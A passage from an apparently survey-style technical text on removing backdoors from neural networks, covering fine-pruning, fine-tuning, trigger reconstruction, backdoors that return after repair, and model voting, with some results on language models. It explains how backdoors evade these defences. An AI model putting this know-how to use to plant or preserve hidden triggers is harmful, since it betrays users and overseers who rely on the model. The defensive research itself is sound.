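$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\,\phi'(w_k \cdot h + b_k)\,h.$$

When a ReLU neuron is inactive, the slope $\phi'$ is zero, so the gradient is zero and its weights stay the same. Pruning removes these neurons. Fine-tuning then recovers the accuracy lost in pruning and changes the remaining neurons.

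### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoored networks:

- The face network recognised 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify anyone as one chosen person.
- The speech network recognised spoken digits, and a background noise made it answer with the next digit up.
- The traffic-sign network repeated the BadNets attack in which a Post-it note causes a random wrong answer.

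For the traffic signs, they defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of the network's clean accuracy lost when the trigger was present. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, and when they tested pruning alone, they stopped once accuracy dropped by more than 4%. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
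|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8%, 100% | about 94%, 0% | 97.8%, 0% | 97.8%, 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0%, 77% | about 95%, 13% | 99.0%, 43.5% | 98.8%, 2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9%, 99.1% | about 81%, 35% | 85.7%, 92.1% | 87.3%, 28.8% |

Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked at least as well as either method alone on every network tested, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning finished within minutes on powerful hardware, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

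The face network fits this explanation less well. Its backdoor neurons clearly had low activations on clean images, so fine-tuning should have left them unchanged, yet fine-tuning alone cut the ASR to zero. Perhaps it changed other layers enough to disconnect those neurons. The evidence that pruning improves on fine-tuning alone comes from the other two networks.

### When the backdoor shares neurons with useful behaviour

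A backdoor can use the same neurons as the normal task instead of spare ones. A ReLU neuron's output can take any positive value, so a network can respond to how strongly a neuron is active as well as to whether it is active at all. In that case, deleting the least active neurons leaves the backdoor intact, and pruning enough to reach the backdoor's neurons also deletes ones the normal task needs.

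Liu and colleagues tested this case on the same three tasks. The difference is clearest in a plot of clean accuracy and ASR against the share of neurons removed. For the ordinary backdoors, both lines were flat at first. ASR fell steeply once 68% to 82% of the layer was gone, while accuracy was still close to its starting value and began to fall only later.

With shared neurons, the ASR on the face network stayed flat until accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, the ASR and accuracy fell together. Reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

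In either case, pruning barely changes accuracy at first, and accuracy is usually the only measure a defender can see. In the face network with shared neurons, about 84% of the layer's neurons were inactive on both clean and triggered images, so a defender could prune most of the layer without losing accuracy or affecting the backdoor.

Fine-tuning repaired much of this weakness. Neurons that are active on clean images receive gradients, so training on clean data can change them.

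| Networks with shared neurons | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning alone | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points in any of these tests. However, fine-pruning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning can settle on weights close to the attacker's that classify clean inputs well but still contain the backdoor, if such weights exist. For example, the handmade backdoors of Hong and colleagues mostly survived fine-pruning.

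Liu and colleagues suggested a stronger but more computationally demanding version that adds noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must remove any backdoor, because fine-tuning then amounts to training from random weights, but they did not say how much is enough. PBP, the defence for malware detectors described earlier, follows this approach.

### Choosing the layer, the budget and the clean set

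Liu and colleagues chose to prune the last convolutional layer because late layers represent an image with few active neurons, so deleting a neuron there has a larger effect. This choice is not reliable against every backdoor. Wu and Wang's experiments with adversarial pruning suggested that a simple trigger may depend mostly on early layers, which the original fine-pruning method does not prune.

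The stopping point matters more on harder tasks, where a network has less capacity to spare. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, tested fine-pruning on an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, using about 12,800 clean images and allowing at most a 2% loss of accuracy. A pruning rate recommended in earlier work caused a larger loss than this, so they cut the rate to 0.1%. The last layer has 512 filters, so this rate would remove at most one, leaving the defence almost entirely fine-tuning. The ASR fell by between 0.1 and 6.6 points, from starting values of 80% or more. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy would have weakened the backdoor further.

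The amount of clean data affects both pruning and fine-tuning. In a small clean set, a neuron that responds to an uncommon feature of one class may appear inactive by chance and be pruned, and fine-tuning then has few images with which to repair the damage. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of networks without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

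In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) varied the clean set across 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The networks included EfficientNet and MobileNet, two compact designs newer than those in the 2018 tests. They report lost accuracy as a ratio, given here as a percentage.

| Clean images per class | Median accuracy reduction | Median ASR after fine-pruning |
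|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 12.4% |

More data did not steadily lower the attack success rate. Fine-pruning removed more of the backdoor with ten images per class than with 100, but it also reduced accuracy much more.

### Pruning without any data

Some defenders have no clean images, so they cannot record activations. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use only the weights to choose which channels to prune. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the network's output, so they expected the channels that detect it to be unusually sensitive to their input.

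The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, computing the exact constant is hard, but it cannot exceed

$$s_k \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} S_i,$$

where $s_k$ is the largest factor by which the channel's own weights can stretch their input, and $S_i$ is the same factor for the whole of an earlier layer $i$. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the values of $s_k$. If $\mu$ is their mean and $d$ their standard deviation, channel Lipschitz pruning deletes every channel with

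$$s_k > \mu + u\,d.$$

If a layer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then $u = 3$ puts the threshold at 1.6, so a channel at 2.1 is removed and one at 1.5 is kept. The network is not fine-tuned afterwards.

Zheng and colleagues confirmed on a BadNets network that the channels with the highest bounds were mostly those the trigger changed most. They also compared their method and fine-pruning on 18-layer ResNets, testing both against seven attacks on each of two datasets. Fine-pruning used 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

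| Average over seven attacks | Accuracy cost | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, channel Lipschitz pruning | 0.67 points | 98.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-pruning | 3.21 points | 98.7% | 39.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, channel Lipschitz pruning | 1.04 points | 97.5% | 1.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, fine-pruning | 4.48 points | 97.5% | 47.2% |

The data-free method was better on both measures, and it took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-pruning's averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10 it cut the ASR to about 3% or less for three attacks, including BadNets, but left it at 67%, 86% and 93% for three others.

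The weak point of channel Lipschitz pruning is the choice of $u$. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. They found that a value of about 9 was best for one VGG network but did not work for other designs. They recommend a value between 3 and 4, but a defender without data can't check whether it suits a particular network. The loss of accuracy also varied, reaching 3.75 points for one clean-label attack.

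The rule also limits how many channels can be deleted. In any list of numbers, at most one in $1 + u^2$ can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean, so the method can delete no more than 10% of a layer's channels with $u = 3$ and no more than 3.8% with $u = 5$. This helps limit the loss of accuracy, but a backdoor that depends on many moderately sensitive channels, instead of a few extreme ones, should mostly survive.

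### Tests on newer networks

Fine-pruning is still the third most common baseline in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. Over 73% of the defences in that review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so good results on these small images are weak evidence of how a defence will perform on other data.

Even on CIFAR-10, recent results depend heavily on the attack. In 2026, Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if its attack success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-pruning removed the BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs. Against four other attacks, including Blended, fine-pruning and two related fine-tuning methods together removed the backdoor in only one of 69 runs.

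The same tests show that the accuracy loss from fine-pruning is easy to underestimate when the starting network has room to improve. Fine-pruning raised the accuracy of the BadNets networks by about 0.2 points, but they had started about 2 points below otherwise identical clean networks, which left fine-tuning some accuracy to recover. The clean networks lost 1.05 points. With another attack, the benchmark's settings had left the networks undertrained, and fine-pruning appeared to improve even their clean counterparts by 1.68 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule, it lowered the clean networks' accuracy by 0.86 points. The 2.4-point gain on traffic signs in 2018 may also be due more to the starting network than to the defence.

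Object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, have been much harder to repair. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested three modern designs, including the transformer-based DINO. The clean set was about 5% of the training data. Below, "detection score" means the standard accuracy score for detectors as a share of its value before the defence, and all figures are medians.

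| Defence | Everyday objects: detection score, ASR | Traffic signs: detection score, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 72%, 97% | 102%, 87% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 98%, 95% | 105%, 72% |
| Fine-pruning | 97%, 95% | 107%, 75% |

Pruning added nothing to fine-tuning here. The ASR fell below 50% only after the pruning threshold passed 50% to 70%, depending on the detector. By then the detection score had dropped severely, and the detectors were no better at labelling triggered objects correctly. Against backdoors that make objects disappear, heavier pruning raised the ASR, because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

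Fine-pruning a transformer also requires deciding what to prune, since most of its layers have no convolutional channels. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), pruning all 12 blocks of a vision transformer mainly reduced accuracy, because the backdoor used neurons that were highly active on clean images.

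*CatBack* (2025) tested fine-pruning on two transformer architectures for tabular data, pruning up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and then fine-tuning for five epochs. On one architecture, this removed the backdoor in small binary classification tasks but failed on a large dataset and on one with many classes. On the other, fine-tuning restored accuracy but the ASR stayed high.

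Better ways of choosing what to prune may help. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that the trigger in a backdoored sentiment classifier still changed 42% of labels after fine-tuning alone, and 30% to 32% after pruning by two other criteria, with accuracy almost unchanged. Dunnett and colleagues (2025) also tried a learned pruning mask on a vision transformer that classified German traffic signs. The mask cut the ASR to below 7% for two attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 4%, but a third backdoor, whose trigger varies from image to image, still worked on 67% to 73% of triggered images.

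## Fine-tuning and retraining on clean data

Fine-tuning without pruning is the simplest repair for a defender who has clean images. It needs less computation than the alternative of training a new network from scratch, which needs the most but certainly removes a backdoor planted in the weights. Two other methods fall between these in computation. One fine-tunes with a second network as a teacher, and the other reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

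### Training a new network

To retrain from scratch, the defender discards every weight and trains a randomly initialised network on trusted data. This removes a backdoor planted by editing the weights, because none of the edited weights remain. If the data still contains poisoned examples, training reintroduces the backdoor.

Filtering the data first does not always solve this. One filter, activation clustering, looks for poisoned examples by how they activate the network. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It failed to remove a BadNets backdoor, and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 58.2%.

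A defender who has a clean copy of all the original training data can retrain the network without losing accuracy compared with an honestly trained one. The only drawback is computing time. In 2018, Liu and colleagues put that time at more than six days for AlexNet, an eight-layer network.

With a small clean set, the loss of accuracy from retraining matters more than the computing time. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained five networks from scratch on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the training data, and the networks reached 61% to 65% accuracy. The backdoored network the researchers wanted to repair had 85.7% accuracy. A new network of the same design had 61.2%, a loss of 24.5 points.

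Distillation avoids some of this loss by training a new network on clean images to copy the old network's outputs. It usually removes an artificial trigger, which never appears in those images. But in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built backdoors triggered by patterns that occur naturally in images, and these still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation.

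### Why a silent neuron survives fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor almost untouched. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned four networks with BadNets backdoors for one epoch, mostly on 10% of the training data. The triggers still worked on 93% to 96% of images. Longer training with more data may not help either. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on a clean copy of all its training data, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 97.8%.

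The main reason, already met in fine-pruning, is that inactive neurons receive no gradient, and clean images often don't activate the neurons the backdoor uses. For example, take a ReLU neuron with the output

$$a = \max(0,\ 3t + 0.2u - 1),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and $u$ measures some ordinary feature, such as a texture. The neuron adds $4a$ to the logit of the target label. On a triggered image with $u = 1.5$, the sum is 2.3 and the target label gains 9.2, usually enough to win. On the same image without the trigger, the sum is −0.7, so the neuron outputs zero.

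The incoming weights and the bias therefore receive no gradient. The outgoing weight, 4, receives none either, because its gradient is a multiple of $a$. The neuron's four numbers stay the same however many such images the defender uses.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the settings Li and colleagues used for fine-tuning, weight decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 1% in total.

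This explanation doesn't cover every backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that changing the training settings can give a network like those in *Fine-Pruning* backdoor neurons that also respond to clean images. These neurons do receive gradients, but fine-tuning may still hardly change a network that already classifies the clean set well, as in the FT-SAM experiments.

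*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) supports this second explanation. It traces the weights during fine-tuning and finds that they often stay in a region where the backdoor works, even when the defender uses all the available clean data. Moving the weights further from their starting values lowered the ASR.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two networks with a different kind of backdoor. The attacker had designed the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons in an already trained network, then retrained the network to link those neurons to the target label. One epoch on clean images reduced the ASR from 99.9% to 10.9% in one network and from 97.6% to zero in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only had to reset a few key neurons. The handmade backdoors of Hong and colleagues were also added after training, but they mostly survived fine-tuning.

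### A higher learning rate

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. Sha and colleagues found that at a low rate the attack success rate could stay high for 100 epochs, while at a rate of 0.1 the backdoor disappeared within one epoch. The higher rate also reduced clean accuracy.

A higher learning rate can't change a neuron that never activates on clean images, because its gradient is zero. But large updates elsewhere in the network change the neuron's inputs, and some clean images may then activate it. Suppose $u$ rises to 6 on one clean image. The neuron's sum becomes 0.2, which wrongly raises the target label's score. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.5, the gradient is 12 for the weight on $u$ and 2 for the bias. The weight on $t$ still has zero gradient, because the image contains no trigger.

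| Invented example | Weight on $u$ | Bias | Support for the target label on the triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.200 | −1.000 | 9.2 |
| One step at η = 0.1 | −1.000 | −1.200 | 1.2 |
| Three steps at η = 0.001 | 0.164 | −1.006 | 9.0 |

At the low learning rate, three steps are just enough to silence the neuron on the clean image. The gradient then returns to zero, and the backdoor is nearly as strong as before. At the high learning rate, a single step goes much further than needed to silence the neuron on that image, and it nearly disables the backdoor.

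Fine-tuning at a high learning rate therefore acts like a large weight perturbation whose direction comes from clean data. Random noise of the same size would strengthen this neuron's response to the trigger about as often as weaken it. The overshoot also damages useful neurons, which lowers accuracy, but further training at a low rate can repair some of the damage.

Sha and colleagues built this into a method called super-fine-tuning. The learning rate repeatedly rises from 0.0003 to a peak and falls back, and the peak drops from 0.1 to 0.001 after ten epochs. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR of a Blended backdoor from 99.7% to 8.2% in about five minutes on one GPU, with 93.7% clean accuracy. However, the main tests used a clean copy of the whole training set, and a defender with that much data could also train a new network.

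With 20% of the data, the method still reduced the Blended backdoor's ASR to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors in the tests with 10% of the data, but it lowered the Blended network's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

A small clean set also reduces accuracy through overfitting, as the network adapts to the few images it sees and gets worse on the rest, according to *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023). *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that reliable repair still depends heavily on having enough suitable clean data.

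Fine-tuning works better when the user is adapting the network to a new task, because the new labels produce larger gradients. Sha and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-100 network and then trained it to classify CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1%, and super-fine-tuning cut it to 9.6% within three epochs. The user has to fine-tune anyway, so the defence takes little or no extra computation.

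### Fine-tuning with a teacher

Neural attention distillation uses a partly repaired copy of the network to guide a second round of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues proposed the following steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on the clean set. This copy is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. Return to the original backdoored network, which is the student.
3. Show both networks the same clean images and compare where in each image their neurons are most active.
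4. Train the student to classify the images correctly and to match the teacher's pattern of activity.

For a convolutional layer with channels $F_1, \dots, F_C$, the attention map adds up the squared activations at each position in the image:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2.$$

The student's loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for differences between the two maps,

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l) \rVert} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l) \rVert} \right\rVert,$$

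where $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, and $l$ runs over three points in the network. Dividing by the length of each map means that only the pattern of activity counts, not its overall strength. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

Li and colleagues argue that the maps give backdoor neurons an extra gradient even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be true of a ReLU neuron that outputs exactly zero, because the slope of a square is zero at zero. The penalty can still change slightly active neurons and the layers that feed inactive ones.

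In 2021, the researchers tested the method against six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs. They gave each defence 5% of the clean training data. The table includes Zhao and colleagues' curve-fitting method, described earlier.

| Defence | Average accuracy cost | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.9 points | 37.4% | 75.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 3.0 points | 67.0% | 99.7% |
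| Curve between two networks | 3.7 points | 25.6% | 64.3% |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.7 points | 7.2% | 19.6% |

Plain fine-tuning did much better in the tests by Li and colleagues than in those by Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.1 and trained for ten epochs. They also shifted the training images and covered parts of them with squares, a common way to reduce overfitting. They suggest that the resulting black edges sometimes resembled a trigger. If so, the altered clean images activated the backdoor and helped the network unlearn it.

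Training the teacher adds one more short run, so the method needs roughly twice the computation of plain fine-tuning. With 1% of the clean data, the average ASR after the defence was 35.9%, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. A teacher trained from scratch on 5% of the data worked about as well against BadNets, but the student's accuracy fell by 11 points because it was trained to match a poor network.

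Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They recommend raising β until accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. In 2022 tests by Sha and colleagues, neural attention distillation was among the defences that failed to remove a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, although Li and colleagues had used it to reduce the ASR of a similar backdoor to 4%.

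### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works like the trigger, then uses it to activate the silent backdoor neurons during fine-tuning. The search relies on the observation that, in a backdoored network, a small change can move images of every other class to the target label, while moving images to other labels usually requires a larger change.

A mask $m$ specifies how strongly the pattern Δ replaces each pixel of an image $x$:

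$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta.$$

For each label $y$, the defender looks for a small mask and a pattern that make the network give that label to nearly all clean images:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ L(y, f(x')) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards success and the second penalises the total size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern worked on more than 99% of images.

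The defender then looks for a label with an unusually small mask. A mask's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. If the median size is 100, the median distance is 10 and one label has a mask of size 40, its index is 60 / 14.8, or about 4. The defender treats a small mask as suspicious if its index is above 2. In the 2019 tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

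Search time grows in proportion to the number of labels. For a face network with 1,283 labels, the search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped the full search early and continued only with the most suspicious labels. A full search of their largest networks could take up to 17 days.

To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean images, usually 10% of the training data, and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them without changing their labels. They then fine-tuned the network on this sample for one epoch. In the one-neuron example, the trigger raises the neuron's sum to 2.3, so all its weights now receive gradients, and training weakens the neuron's link to the target label.

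| Network | Accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | ASR with clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5%, 97.7% | 99.9%, 0.6% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5%, 92.9% | 97.4%, 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.5%, 97.9% | 97.2%, 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.7%, 97.4% | 97.0%, 6.1% | 93.3% |

The largest accuracy loss was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. Fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points and left the backdoor in place. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. For the two networks whose attacker had targeted chosen neurons, the search found patterns that were much smaller than the real triggers and in different places, but fine-tuning with them still cut the ASR to 3.7% in one and zero in the other.

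The search is most reliable when a backdoor uses one small trigger that works on every class. On traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. If several triggers lead to the same label, one search may find only one of them. With nine such triggers, Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of search and repair to bring each trigger's ASR below 5%. A trigger that works on only one class, like those of Eggen and colleagues, requires a separate search for each pair of labels.

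Later tests confirm that the result depends on the attack. Sha and colleagues reported that Neural Cleanse missed three of five attacks on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed FT-SAM) tested Neural Cleanse against eight attacks. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the ASR dropped to 18% or less for six attacks. The other two, both clean-label attacks, still worked on 81% and nearly 100% of triggered images. The studies disagree about an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, which Neural Cleanse missed in Sha and colleagues' test but reduced to an ASR of 2.7% in the 2026 test.

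### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR after a repair doesn't prove that the network has lost the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that a little further tuning on data with very few triggered examples often restored it. The same tuning had little effect on a network that had never had a backdoor, so the repaired networks must have kept something from the original attack.

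The figures below are averages over four attacks on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They include results for a repair that used the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender normally couldn't do.

| Network | Accuracy cost of the repair | ASR after the repair | ASR after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 1.5 points | 3.0% | 87.3% |
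| Newer form of trigger reconstruction | 1.9 points | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 1.1 points | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never backdoored | – | 0.7% | 2.7% |

This matters most when someone else will fine-tune the repaired network on data that an attacker can influence. The attacker could also plant a backdoor in a clean network, but would need more poisoned examples or more training. Sha and colleagues had seen a similar difference in 2022, when a repaired network relearned a BadNets backdoor in two epochs and a clean network needed seven to learn it.

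Min and colleagues also brought backdoors back without further tuning the repaired weights. They made small additional changes to triggered images, which raised the ASR by an average of 66 points. When Dunnett and colleagues ran a similar test on German traffic signs, their learned pruning mask was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that a backdoor also returned in a language-model add-on, where one epoch of tuning raised the ASR from zero to 100%.

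Min and colleagues explain the problem by how far the repair moves the network from its backdoored weights. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored weights and $W_1$ the repaired ones. The networks on the straight line between them have the weights

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

At $t = 0.5$, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. By about this point, the ASR had risen by more than 20 points for most repairs. After fine-tuning with the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. Most repairs therefore stop close to the region where the backdoor works, and a little further tuning can return the network to it.

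### Path-aware minimisation

To test this explanation, Min and colleagues designed path-aware minimisation, which pushes the repaired network further along the line. The defender first reconstructs a trigger and adds it to some clean images without changing their labels. At each training step, the method temporarily moves the current weights $W$ a distance ρ back towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

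$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert}\right).$$

The two-part step resembles FT-SAM's, but its perturbation moves the weights towards those of the known backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger and the reconstructed trigger produces a larger gradient.

| Path-aware minimisation in 2024 | Accuracy, before and after | ASR after the repair | ASR after further tuning |
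|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6%, 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8%, 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.1%, 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. A larger ρ makes the backdoor harder to restore but reduces accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used different values of ρ for different attacks. For a defender who doesn't know the attack, they suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set minimum.

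Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and got much worse results. They also introduced BI-BAU, which alters clean images until the backdoored network treats them as triggered, while keeping their main content recognisable. The network then trains on these images using their correct labels and extra penalties that protect the weights most important for clean images.

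| Average over ten attacks | Accuracy cost | ASR after the repair | ASR after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.0 points | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 7.2 points | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 6.1 points | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 3.0 points | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Path-aware minimisation and BI-BAU both reduced accuracy by more than the 5 points allowed. Even on BadNets, further tuning after path-aware minimisation brought the attack success rate back up to 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues argue that the method relies too heavily on the reconstructed trigger, which is often inaccurate when the backdoor and the useful behaviour depend on similar features.

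Even fine-tuning with the real trigger didn't always prevent the backdoor from returning. For an attack that uses reflections as triggers, this fine-tuning first reduced the attack success rate to 2.6%, but further tuning raised the rate to 70.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also built two attacks to defeat BI-BAU by training the network to represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class. BI-BAU still kept the average ASR to 7.7% after further tuning, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points.

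## Using several different models

Pruning, fine-tuning and weight perturbation are all meant to repair one suspect network. Model diversification leaves that network unchanged and runs it alongside several others. The defender takes the label that most of the networks give for each input, so a backdoor in one network changes only one vote. This works only if most of the other networks don't respond to the same trigger with the same label.

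### One vote in five

Suppose five networks each classify 95% of images correctly, with ten possible labels, and make their mistakes independently. If one of them has a backdoor, it adds one vote for the target label when an image contains the trigger. At least three of the four clean networks still give the correct label for 98.6% of images, so the attack almost never works.

If two of the five networks share the backdoor, both vote for the target label, and all three clean networks must be right to outvote them. They are all right for 85.7% of images. For nearly all the other images, about 14% of the total, the target label ties or wins. If three networks share the backdoor, they form a majority and the attack always works.

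If the defender runs five copies of one backdoored network, a triggered image brings the target label all five votes. Suppose that each network has a chance $q$ of containing the attacker's backdoor. For five independent networks, the chance that the backdoor controls a majority is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} q^i (1-q)^{5-i}.$$

At $q = 10\%$ this is 0.9%. For five copies of one network it is still 10%, although running them takes five times as much computation as running one.

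An attacker can switch several networks' votes to the same wrong label with one trigger only if their backdoors share that trigger and target label. If all five networks have backdoors but each responds to a different trigger, any one trigger changes at most one vote.

A defender with only two networks cannot take a majority vote, but can have a person check every input on which the networks disagree. In the example above, two clean networks would disagree on almost 10% of ordinary images, which may be too many to check.

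### How different the networks need to be

The table lists four kinds of diversity, from strongest to weakest.

| How the networks differ | Which networks one attack can reach |
|---|---|
| Different suppliers and data | One, unless the suppliers share data or a base model |
| Separate parts of one dataset | Every network whose part contains enough poisoned examples |
| Different random seeds or designs, same data | All of them if the data is poisoned, but only one if the attacker edits one network's weights |
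| Noisy copies of one network | All of them |

Even models from separate suppliers may not be independent. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He et al., 2024) describes an attack on the weights of a pre-trained language model that survives fine-tuning on clean data by another developer. Two suppliers who started from that model could therefore sell models with the same backdoor.

Two networks trained separately on the same poisoned data would both vote for the target label on images containing the trigger. When Zhao and colleagues trained such a pair, the trigger worked on 99.9% of images in one and 98% in the other.

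A defender who controls training can make an attack on one network less likely to work on the others. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained sets of three to eight networks together on CIFAR-10, with a penalty whenever a change to an image that fooled one network also fooled another. Attacks transferred between these networks much less often than between networks trained by an earlier diversity method, and clean accuracy did not fall.

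However, they tested only adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a network nobody has tampered with. Their penalty does not remove poisoned examples, and the rest of the training still rewards every network for learning them.

### Noisy copies of one network

Taking a vote among several noisy copies of a network amounts to adding random noise to its weights. All the copies start with the same backdoor, and the vote tends to cancel any damage the noise does to that backdoor.

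The earlier last-layer example shows why. The table adds the chance that a majority of independent noisy copies flips.

| Invented example, σ = 0.2 | One noisy copy | Vote of five | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak backdoor fails | 43% | 37% | 8% |
| Clean answer fails | 24% | 9% | practically never |
| Strong backdoor fails | 0.2% | practically never | practically never |

Each copy flips less than half the time, so adding copies brings the vote closer to the original network's answer. This restores lost accuracy, but it restores the backdoor too. (CRFL's vote among noisy copies differs because CRFL also intervenes during training.)

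Two papers often cited in support of noisy copies tested them on adversarial examples, not backdoors. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to small convolutional networks. Clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 96.2% on German traffic signs, and stayed at 99.3% on handwritten digits.

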